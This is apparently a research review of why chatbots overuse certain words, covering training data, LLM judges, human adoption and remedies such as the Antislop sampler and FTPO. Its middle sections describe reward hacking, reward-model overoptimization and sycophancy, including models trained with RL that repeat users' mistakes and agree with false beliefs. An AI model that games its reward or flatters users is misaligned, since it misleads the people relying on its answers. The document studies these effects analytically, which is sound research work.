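Developers often use answers from other models as SFT examples, which can pass on a vocabulary that their own raters never saw. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five commercial chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, it was still right 88.9% of the time. Much of what distinguishes one chatbot from another must therefore be its choice of words.

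They then trained the base versions of Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the two models fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the reverse experiment, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. SFT on another model's answers can thus make different models sound alike and copies of the same model sound different.

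Commercial chatbots also resemble each other to some extent. When Sun and colleagues gave Grok's answers to a classifier that hadn't been trained on Grok, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. The classifier had to choose one of the models it was trained on, and the two companies may have used similar methods or web text, so the result doesn't prove that xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's answers. Copying between developers can't explain most of today's overused expressions, since Druck and colleagues found that 65% were specific to one developer's models.

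Preference data can have the same influence if it contains other models' answers, as OLMo 2's did. If many of those models overuse a word, training may favor it even if the developer's own model previously used it only as often as people do.

#### When models do the judging

The available evidence suggests that a judging model will more often reward words that other models overuse than limit their spread by marking them down.

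*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analyzed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Laurito's team had five models write descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, then had the same models choose between each description and a human one. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time. The models chose model-written paper abstracts about 61% of the time on average.

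At a beta of 0.1, a 61% preference for a single word would multiply that word's odds by about 88, but the preference here reflects every difference between a human abstract and a model's. The percentages may also understate how strongly the models respond to the text. In the runs that recorded which text came first, the order alone decided a median of 40% of the items, which pulls the results toward 50%.

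Żatuchin also tested whether models particularly favored their own writing. The difference of 1.9 percentage points across 21,828 choices was not statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Using another company's model as the judge might not help much, because these models seem to share a preference for model-written text.

One reason may be familiarity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judging models favored texts with low perplexity, meaning texts they can easily predict, whether or not they had written them. Familiarity may not be the only reason, because *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favored their own texts when the comparison included only texts in each judge's lowest quarter of perplexity. On a scale where 1 means no such bias, the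 judges scored 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions.

If familiarity affects a judge's ratings, a model that has learned to overuse a word could pass it on to other models by judging their responses. Typicality bias counts against "delves" only if the judge finds "explores" more familiar. A chatbot that writes "delves" more often than "explores" would favor "delves" instead. None of these studies tested single words, so this is a prediction.

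### Raters who use chatbots

Workers hired to provide human judgments may use chatbots instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarize scientific abstracts. The researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a classifier for AI-written text.

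This is most relevant to SFT, for which people write example answers. If a third of them paste in a chatbot's text, the new model will learn that chatbot's vocabulary from examples its developers believe people wrote. Choosing between two answers takes much less typing, so raters have less reason to use a chatbot, but some may still ask one which answer is better when both are long. Veselovsky and colleagues note that their estimate may not apply to other tasks. Raters who worked before ChatGPT's release could not have used it, so this route can only have strengthened or prolonged the overuse of words like "delve" in later models.

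### Words that people pick up from chatbots

Raters who don't use a chatbot on the job could also be influenced by one, if they have already absorbed its vocabulary. Published writing is poor evidence for this, because a chatbot may have written it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, from which they tried to remove scripted episodes.

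Researchers first had several GPT models edit human texts and noted which words the models added most. To estimate how often podcasters would have used each word without ChatGPT, they combined other words that the models did not favor, weighting them so that their past use matched that of the word in question. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than this estimate predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was 32% in education and 31% in business, though the education result was not quite statistically significant. In sports podcasts, use of the word declined slightly.

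The pattern extended beyond "delve". Of the 36 words that GPT models favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and eight became less common, although only 15 of these changes were clear. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 28 earlier dates, using periods that ended before ChatGPT's release, and found no comparable rise. This makes it less likely that the rise simply continued an older trend.

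Many speakers later stopped using "delve". Its use peaked around mid-2024. In the last six months of the recordings, which end in April 2026, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and that newer models also used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which have attracted less attention, remained more common.

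#### An experiment with a picture game

The podcasts can't show whether people picked up the words by talking to chatbots or by reading text chatbots wrote. Yakura and colleagues therefore had 496 people play a guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described pictures using one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. Participants picked out the picture and then described it aloud.

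Participants used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures for an imagined human partner and still used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, compared with 23% for the alternative. When they had to choose between the two words, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants reported noticing a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

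Random assignment shows that the chatbot caused the difference. The experiment took place in one session, so it is unknown how long the difference lasts. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people, so chatbots may not influence vocabulary more than people do. But chatbots talk to far more people than any one person can, so they could give many people the same new habit at once.

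#### A changing baseline

If people adopt a model's words, comparisons with current human text will understate how much the model overuses them. In ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts, "delves" occurs 183 times per million words, which is about 870 times its frequency in PubMed in 2020 but only about 13 times its frequency in 2024. Most of that change probably comes from authors who used models to write or edit, since "delves" rose about 68-fold in PubMed while "delve" rose by less than half in podcasts. The comparison is rough because papers and podcasts use language differently, but it supports Holzwarth and colleagues' view that direct editing matters much more than people's changing habits.

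Researchers can avoid the problem by using human text from before ChatGPT's release, as Graphite did. But that baseline gets less suitable every year, because English also changes for other reasons. A model that uses a newly popular word as often as people now do would seem to overuse it.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an independent reference for training models. They are right that people and models now influence each other's language. But people's spoken use of the words ChatGPT overuses rose by tens of percent, and some of that rise has already reversed, so human speech is still far from a copy of ChatGPT's.

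The effect on ratings could matter more, because training can amplify a slight preference. The 63% preference in the picture game was much stronger than the 52.4% preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment, though choosing a name for an object is very different from choosing between two abstracts. If exposure affects ratings in a similar way, people who use chatbots every day may favor answers that contain those chatbots' words and so help pass them on to the next model.

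Recognizing a word as typical of chatbots could have the opposite effect. Participants in Juzek and Ward's experiments tended not to choose abstracts that opened with "delve" or contained "nuanced", and podcasters seem to have grown wary of "delve" as well. Raters might therefore come to favor a word while it goes unnoticed, then turn against it once it becomes known as a chatbot word. That could help explain why the overused words keep changing, although developers' corrections could also help explain it. Researchers could test this by having people talk to a chatbot that uses either "pivotal" or "central", then asking them to rate pairs of answers that differ only in that word.

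## When overused words are a form of reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring highly on a measured reward without achieving what the developers wanted it to measure. In RLHF, developers presumably want answers that users find helpful. They can't measure that directly, so they have raters choose between answers and train a reward model to predict the choices. A language model can then score higher by overusing a word if raters choose answers that aren't really better, or if the reward model is wrong about what raters would choose.

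Some overuse involves neither error. A model can pick up a word from the example answers it was trained on, as OLMo 3.1 32B apparently did with "serendipity". In that case there is no reward to hack, unless a reward model selected the examples.

### Three reasons why "crucial" could earn a reward

Suppose preference training has made a chatbot write "crucial" far more often than people do. Its raters may like the word, and would choose a sentence with "crucial" over the same sentence with "important" even if they had more time to think. In that case, the model has learned what its raters prefer. Readers who dislike the word can object that the developers asked the wrong people, but that is a disagreement about whose taste should count.

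Raters may take a word like "crucial" as a sign of quality. A person who calls one step of a procedure crucial has often worked out which steps matter, so a hurried rater might prefer an answer that contains the word. But a model can write "crucial" without having worked that out. If the rater would no longer prefer the answer after checking it, the model's use of the word is reward hacking, even though the reward model correctly predicted the rater's choice.

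The reward model may also overrate "crucial". Perhaps answers containing the word won slightly more often because they were more accurate, and the reward model learned to score the word itself highly. Raters who compared the same sentence with and without the word would have no preference.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by using pairs of texts that differ only in the overused word. Raters would judge each pair both in a hurry and with plenty of time, and the reward model would judge the same pairs.

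| Why "crucial" earns a reward | Hurried raters | Same raters with time to check | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like the word | Prefer it | Prefer it | Prefers it |
| Raters take it as a sign of quality | Prefer it | No preference | Prefers it |
| The reward model overrates it | No preference | No preference | Prefers it |

Experts should judge the pairs too, because only someone who knows the subject can tell whether a step is crucial. But experts may also have their own tastes, so their judgments can't replace the comparison between hurried and unhurried raters.

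Another test would have people compare each new version of the model with the starting version as training raises the reward model's score. If the reward model is overrating the word, people's preference for the newer versions should level off or fall while the score keeps rising. If the word is misleading raters, hurried raters should keep preferring the newer versions, but careful readers should not.

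Researchers don't seem to have run any of these tests on a single overused word. The 2025 experiment by Juzek and Ward compared whole abstracts that differed in many words, and it included neither a group of unhurried experts nor a reward model. Its participants' slight preference for Llama's vocabulary could come from taste or from a mistaken belief about quality. Researchers have run some of these tests on other features of text. They have compared people's choices with those of reward models for jargon, the closest of these features to overused words. They have also tracked the quality of answers as a reward model's score rises, though models judged the quality. They don't seem to have compared hurried raters with unhurried ones.

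### How a rising score can hide worse answers

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how this happens with reward models. Buying enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores, and then scored its answers with the gold model.

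The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on, for example, the size of the reward model. A larger $a$ means that answers improve faster, and a larger $b$ means that the improvement runs out sooner. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d=e^{a/b}$, which is about 2.7 times as far. Since $d$ is a square root, the peak comes at only about 14% of the KL divergence at which the whole gain has disappeared. For most of that range, the measured score is rising while the answers get worse.

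Larger reward models and more preference data improved the gold score and reduced the over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. It had about the same effect as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

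A reward can go wrong for word choice in the same ways as for answer length. "Crucial" may be common in good answers because careful writers use it, in which case adding it to a careless answer doesn't improve the answer. The reward model's training data may also have contained the word only once or twice per answer. When the language model starts to write it in every paragraph, the reward model has to score a kind of text that was absent from that data.

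The experiment uses a gold model in place of human raters, so it can only detect disagreement between a reward model and its labels. If raters mistook "crucial" for a sign of quality, a gold model trained on their choices would make the same mistake. Its score would keep rising as the word spread, and the experiment would not detect the problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the difference between what labelers choose and what people want.

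Later work found the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the formula also fits DPO and related methods. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

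*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the range in which a higher measured reward means a lower true reward. A model can hack the reward without over-optimizing it in this strict sense, for example by using "crucial" in every answer if the word raises the score and leaves the quality unchanged. Measuring quality alone would miss this problem, so researchers would also have to check how much of the gain in score comes from the word.

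### How much of the gain comes from length

Singhal and colleagues (2023) did that kind of check for length in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B models with RLHF on three datasets. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In RLCD, a dataset of conversations, a model had been instructed to write both the better and the worse answers.

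RLHF made the answers longer in all three cases, and for WebGPT they grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Singhal and colleagues then grouped answers of similar length and compared the scores before and after training within each group, so that length could not explain any remaining improvement.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the data | Correlation between length and reward | Share of reward gain not due to length |
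|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

WebGPT's annotators chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but almost all of the gain in reward came from length. A slight preference in the data can thus dominate a reward model's scores. The size of the preference didn't predict the size of the effect, since WebGPT had the weakest preference for longer answers and the strongest correlation between length and reward. Stack's answers were already near the maximum length before RLHF and had less room to grow, which probably explains part of why a smaller share of its gain came from length.

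Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to how the reward models learned. The models' predictions remained uncertain for most of the training pairs, and their confident predictions mostly followed the rule that longer is better. Their confident errors usually occurred because the shorter answer was the preferred one. If the differences that matter to raters are hard to learn, a reward model can rely on an easier feature instead, even one that raters care little about.

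Any two answers can be compared by length, but few pairs differ in whether they contain a given rare word. Common words such as "crucial" are therefore more likely to show the same effect than rarer ones such as "intricate".

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a simple rule that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Models trained with this rule beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained with ordinary reward models. However, the judges were OpenAI models imitating human annotators, and they may also have been biased toward longer answers. Training with the rule also seems to have changed the answers in ways other than length. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer texts than training with the rule did, but these won only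 48% of the time.

More recent work has questioned whether a preference for length is always a mistake. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues divide an answer's success into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information it contains. Longer answers often contain more information, so raters may have good reason to prefer them. This defense is much weaker for "crucial", because replacing "important" with "crucial" adds no information unless the thing described is decisive.

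### Jargon and other features that people like less than reward models do

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) contains the most relevant comparison between people and reward models. It examines five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each one, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Because both versions were rewritten, the main difference between them should be the feature itself.

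One plain answer about exercise mentions "healthy blood pressure and body weight", while the version with jargon uses "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". This comparison comes closer to testing vocabulary than comparisons of length or lists do, although such terms are much harder to understand than "crucial" or "intricate".

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Four reward models judged the same pairs, as did GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. People also liked structure, so on that feature the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Across all features, the disagreement rate was 39.4%.

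Part of that disagreement comes from noise in the human judgments. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two texts, a majority of three people will choose it about 65% of the time, so even a model that always picked the better text would disagree with the majority in about 35% of pairs. But noise can't easily explain why the reward models chose jargon and vague answers so much more often overall than people did.

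#### From the training data to the reward model

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. That is close to the 52.4% that Juzek and Ward found for Llama's vocabulary, and similarly uncertain. If 500 of the pairs differed in jargon, for example, the result would be about two standard errors above an even split. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the preferences as human, but Skywork combines several datasets, and some of the labels may come from models.

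They then measured how strongly each feature correlated with preferences in the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. People's preference for jargon was weaker in these pairs than in the training data, probably because jargon in ordinary answers comes with something people value, such as detail, and the rewritten pairs separate the two. The reward models still rewarded jargon by itself.

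This looks like a reward model overrating a feature, but the raters who labeled the training data may also have taken jargon as a sign of quality. The participants had to justify their choices in writing, so they probably read more carefully than many paid raters do. If those raters were hurried and preferred jargon, the reward models would have learned their preference correctly, and careful participants would still disagree with it. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to show the same pairs to hurried raters.

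The models that acted as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. The four reward models favored flattery less than people did, so a reward can favor unnecessary technical words without favoring flattery.

#### Teaching reward models to ignore a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. The new pairs taught the reward models that an answer with a lot of jargon could still be worse. They then continued training the reward models on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

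After the extra training, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not overrated these two features to begin with, so the training pushed them too far in the other direction.

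The same could easily happen with words. Pairs in which "crucial" always appears in the worse answer would teach a reward model to penalize the word even where it is the right one. Developers would first need to know how much people like the word, which again requires pairs that differ only in that word. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested only the corrected reward models, not chatbots trained with them, so it is unclear how much less jargon such chatbots would write.

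### Flattery and convincing mistakes

Research on sycophancy offers the best evidence that raters can reward an answer for a quality it lacks. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. The statistical model was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

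No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness helped too. A six-point advantage means a 56% preference, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. At a beta of 0.1, that difference would multiply the odds of such an answer by about 11.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether good writing could make up for a false claim. They collected 266 common misconceptions and generated answers that either agreed with the misconception or corrected it. To make the false answers as persuasive as possible, they had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the false answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections with a good explanation usually scored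 higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

People also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on the harder topics. They weren't allowed to look anything up, so they had to judge partly by how convincing an answer sounded. Juzek and Ward suspect that raters make the same mistake when they skim unfamiliar text. But the experiment demonstrates the mistake for entire arguments, which may persuade a reader much more than a single adjective can.

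Optimizing for the reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to adjust its feedback to please the user and to repeat a user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model only to select the best of up to 32 answers, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell. A reward that favors agreement also favors other qualities, including truthfulness, so optimizing for it can increase or decrease sycophancy. Similarly, a reward model could favor "crucial" in a test with isolated pairs, but training might not make the word more frequent if other rewarded features made it less likely.

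Later studies have weakened the case that preference data is the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that most of it was already present before preference training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and considered whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Simply counting agreeable answers therefore exaggerates the fault in the data. Counting uses of "crucial" has the same weakness, since raters may have preferred the word mainly in answers about things that really were crucial.

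### Is a harmless habit reward hacking?

Some people would object that an unnecessary "crucial" is too trivial to count as reward hacking, because the answer is just as correct with it and most readers won't notice. Using the same term for this and for a model that deceives its raters could make serious cases sound less serious.

The definition of reward hacking doesn't require harm. If a word raises the reward without making the answer any better for the user, the reward has failed to measure what the developers wanted. It's reasonable to call this a minor case, but it is still reward hacking. The habit has also caused some harm. Nigerian writers who had always used words like "delve" had to defend themselves against accusations of using ChatGPT.

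One can also argue that overused words are a visible sign of a reward that also favors faults that are harder to see. Anyone can count "crucial", but checking whether an answer is vague or misleading takes much more work. Encouragingly, OpenAI found a faulty reward by investigating the overuse of "goblin", an odd but mostly harmless word. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested also fit this argument, since they overrated both jargon, which is easy to spot, and vagueness, which is harder to spot.

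Wu and colleagues give reasons to be careful with this inference. Counting phrases cannot detect flattery, because that requires checking what a model endorsed. A model can flatter a user in one sentence without any stock phrases, and even a model that constantly repeats itself can reject a false claim. The findings of Bharadwaj and colleagues also support this caution, because reward models that overrated jargon did not overrate flattery.

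Still, Wu and colleagues describe a study in which a change of style had serious side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. Their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes matter, and the models agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the damage. But sounding warmer is a much broader change than using a few extra adjectives, and nobody has found that training a model to write "crucial" makes it less accurate.

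The claim that overused words are a warning sign would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could measure how much higher each of a few dozen reward models scores "crucial" than "important", and how often each scores a convincing false answer above a correct one. If the two measures rise together, counting words would be a quick way to find bad rewards. Even then, a low count wouldn't prove that a reward was good, because developers can suppress a well-known word and leave the rest of the reward unchanged.

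### Misaligned with whom?

Juzek and Ward call word overuse "a sort of misalignment". They consider a model misaligned with a group of people if its output doesn't match that group's opinions, values or expectations. By this definition, a model can be aligned with its raters but misaligned with its users. Whether the overuse is a failure, and whether developers should do anything about it, then depends on whose preferences about words a model should reflect, which Juzek and Ward leave open.

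Their view is strongest if raters simply like the words, because then raters and users have different tastes and neither group is mistaken. But users' tastes should count for more, since developers pay raters to stand in for them. If users dislike the result, the raters were a poor sample, however sincere their choices. Disagreements among users are harder to resolve, since someone in Lagos and someone in London may want different words from the same chatbot.

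When raters take the words as a sign of quality, overuse fails by the standards of both raters and users, so it matters much less which group's standards we apply. The raters wanted good answers and preferred ones containing "crucial" because they thought the word indicated quality. A model that adds it to weak answers doesn't give raters or users what they want. Overuse also fails both groups when the reward model overrates the word, and then the model doesn't even match the raters' immediate choices.

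Juzek and Ward's results also make it hard to say that Llama reflects the taste of people like their participants. A 52.4% preference is closer to indifference than to a shared expectation. The participants also tended not to choose the abstracts with "nuanced", the word whose frequency had risen most between Llama's two versions.

Even a real preference for a word would not justify a large increase in its use, because raters judge one pair of answers at a time. Someone might like "crucial" in a single answer and be tired of it by the tenth, but the preference label records only the first reaction. A better test would have raters read ten of the model's answers in a row, then ten in which "crucial" appears only as often as in human writing, and choose the set they prefer. If they chose the second set, the model would be misaligned even with the people whose preferences it had learned from.

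## What has been tried to reduce the overuse

Developers can change the examples a model learns from, train it against particular phrases, or intervene while it writes. They publish few figures on how well their own efforts work, so most of the measurements below come from small experiments by outsiders.

### Changing the data

One remedy is to limit unwanted phrases in the SFT examples, as Meta did for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), models wrote most of the training data for this stage, and in early rounds it contained too many emojis and exclamation points. Meta wrote rules to remove or edit such samples. To make the model less apologetic, Meta also identified overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and balanced the share of samples containing them. Meta gives no before-and-after counts, so we can't tell how well this worked.

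Balancing has to counteract the way Meta selected many of its examples. The model usually wrote between 10 and 30 answers to a request, and a reward model picked the best one. Suppose one answer in ten contains "crucial". If the reward model picked an answer with the word whenever it could, the word would appear in 65% of the selected examples with 10 answers to choose from, and in 96% with 30. A real reward model's choice depends on many other features of an answer, so the increase would be far smaller. Balancing "I apologize" also does nothing to reduce "crucial". Llama 3.2-3B, a later and smaller model, still overused words such as "nuanced" in Juzek and Ward's test.

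Developers could also recruit a more varied group of raters. If only some raters like a word, this would weaken the overall preference but not remove it. If half of the raters chose the overused word 52.4% of the time and the other half had no preference, the average would be 51.2%. By the formula for the optimum, the word's odds would then rise 1.6-fold instead of 2.6-fold at a beta of 0.1, and about 120-fold instead of 15,000-fold at a beta of 0.01. To cancel the rise, some raters would have to dislike the word about as much as others like it. If educated people in most countries prefer formal words, recruiting from more countries would change little.

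### Antislop: finding and blocking phrases

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, developed software that finds a model's overused phrases, blocks them as the model writes, and then trains the model to avoid them. To find these phrases, they had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction from Reddit prompts and divided each word's frequency in the fiction by its frequency in human text. They did the same for two- and three-word sequences, ignoring very common words such as "the". In stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common as in human text, and "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common.

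For single words, the human baseline was a general list of word frequencies, while the models wrote only fiction. This difference probably explains part of the apparent overuse of "nodded" and "whispered", which were among the most overused words for most of the 67 models. It is a less convincing explanation for "flickered", which was among the most overused words for 66 of them.

The simplest way to block a word is to forbid its first token. But if a model builds "catatonic" from the tokens "cat" and "atonic", forbidding "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. The Antislop sampler waits until the whole banned phrase has appeared, returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and picks again. The new probability is

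$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\cdot 10^{-10s},$$

where $s$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the ban.

A weak ban still allows a word when the model has no good alternative. In one of Paech and colleagues' examples, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "mural" 0.0005. With $s=0.2$, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "mural". The sampler discards any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one, so only "tapestry" remains. With $s=0.4$, the sampler removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them.

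At full strength, the sampler removed all the banned phrases from Gemma's stories, and GPT-5 rated the results higher than Gemma's ordinary stories. Forbidding the first token of each banned phrase instead lowered the rating from 68 to 28 out of 100 when the list had 8,000 entries. The sampler's main drawback is that it slows writing. With 1,000 banned phrases, output per second fell by 69%, so a text would take about 3 times as long to write. With 8,000, it fell by 96%, so a text would take about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues consider these worst cases, since few users would need such long lists.

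### Antislop: training the model to avoid them

To avoid that drawback, Paech and colleagues used the sampler to produce training data without human raters. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase, and several plausible replacements. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token is "Elara", and the preferred ones include "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

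Their training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), works on this single choice. Let $y_c$ be the model's raw score for a preferred token, before it converts scores into probabilities, and $y_r$ its score for the rejected token. Each preferred token contributes to the loss in proportion to

$$w_c\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{\,m-(y_c-y_r)}\right),\qquad w_c=\min\!\left(1,\;\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{m-(y_c-y_r)}{m}\right)\right).$$

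Once a preferred token leads the rejected token by the margin $m$, its weight $w_c$ is zero and training stops pushing the two apart. At the default margin of 2, this happens when a replacement is about seven times as probable as "Elara".

DPO has no such stopping point, and it raises only one preferred token per example. FTPO also penalizes moving the model's scores away from their original values, with some freedom for the preferred and rejected tokens but none for the rest of the vocabulary. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled FTPO's stopping point, the writing rating fell from 68 to 20 and the model began repeating single words.

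The table compares the two methods applied to Gemma with the same training pairs. GPT-5 gave the writing ratings, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the long stories. The diversity score measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model set to 100.

| Version of Gemma | Banned phrases removed | Writing rating | Long-story rating | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
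| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO was better than DPO on every measure here, but it still had side effects. With 2,000 banned phrases, the long-story rating fell by almost four points, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9%. With 8,000 phrases, neither score fell. A shorter list is unlikely to do more damage than a longer one, so chance may explain part of these differences.

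The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DPO, because the table shows results for a beta of 0.1. In a separate test with a beta of 1.0, DPO removed 75% of 1,000 banned phrases while keeping writing quality within 1% of the original. FTPO removed 94%. Llama 3.3 70B was easier to damage than Gemma, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, and FTPO removed just 66% of the banned phrases.

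All of these tests used creative writing, and language models judged its quality. These models tend to rate model-written text higher, which should bias them against a method that removes its typical phrases. The stable ratings are therefore somewhat reassuring, but they don't show that readers prefer the new stories. Paech and colleagues call for tests with human raters.

The results show that preference training can greatly change how often a phrase appears when every pair differs at exactly the right token and every label points the same way. The slight preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment is a much weaker signal.

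### Training against "not X, but Y"

A construction is harder to remove than a name, because it can begin with many tokens and is sometimes the right choice. *Artificial Epanorthosis* first measured how often three sizes of Anthropic's Claude used emphatic self-correction in different genres. A program counted forms such as "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y" per 10,000 words, and the paper divided each model's rate by the human rate for the same genre.

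In speeches, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people used it 14.9 times. Some of the human speeches are by Jefferson and Lincoln, so period style may explain part of this gap. In answers to informal questions, the rates were 1.3 for the models and 8.2 for people. Essays, journalism and encyclopedia articles showed no significant difference. The differences in speeches and informal answers would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once.

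The program's errors could also distort the comparison. When two people checked an Italian version, 82% of its hits in model-written text were real cases, compared with only 17% in human text. If the English version had the same error rates, the adjusted ratio for speeches would be about 11, and the models would use the construction in informal answers nearly as often as people do. This correction is rough because it ignores the cases the program missed, but it suggests the raw counts may seriously understate the overuse.

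The paper then tested remedies in Italian. The figures below are again uses per 10,000 words. They are comparable only within each row, because the experiments used different prompts and sometimes different models.

| Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT on 797 plain answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
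| Best of six answers | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the answer | 59.9 | 0.0 |

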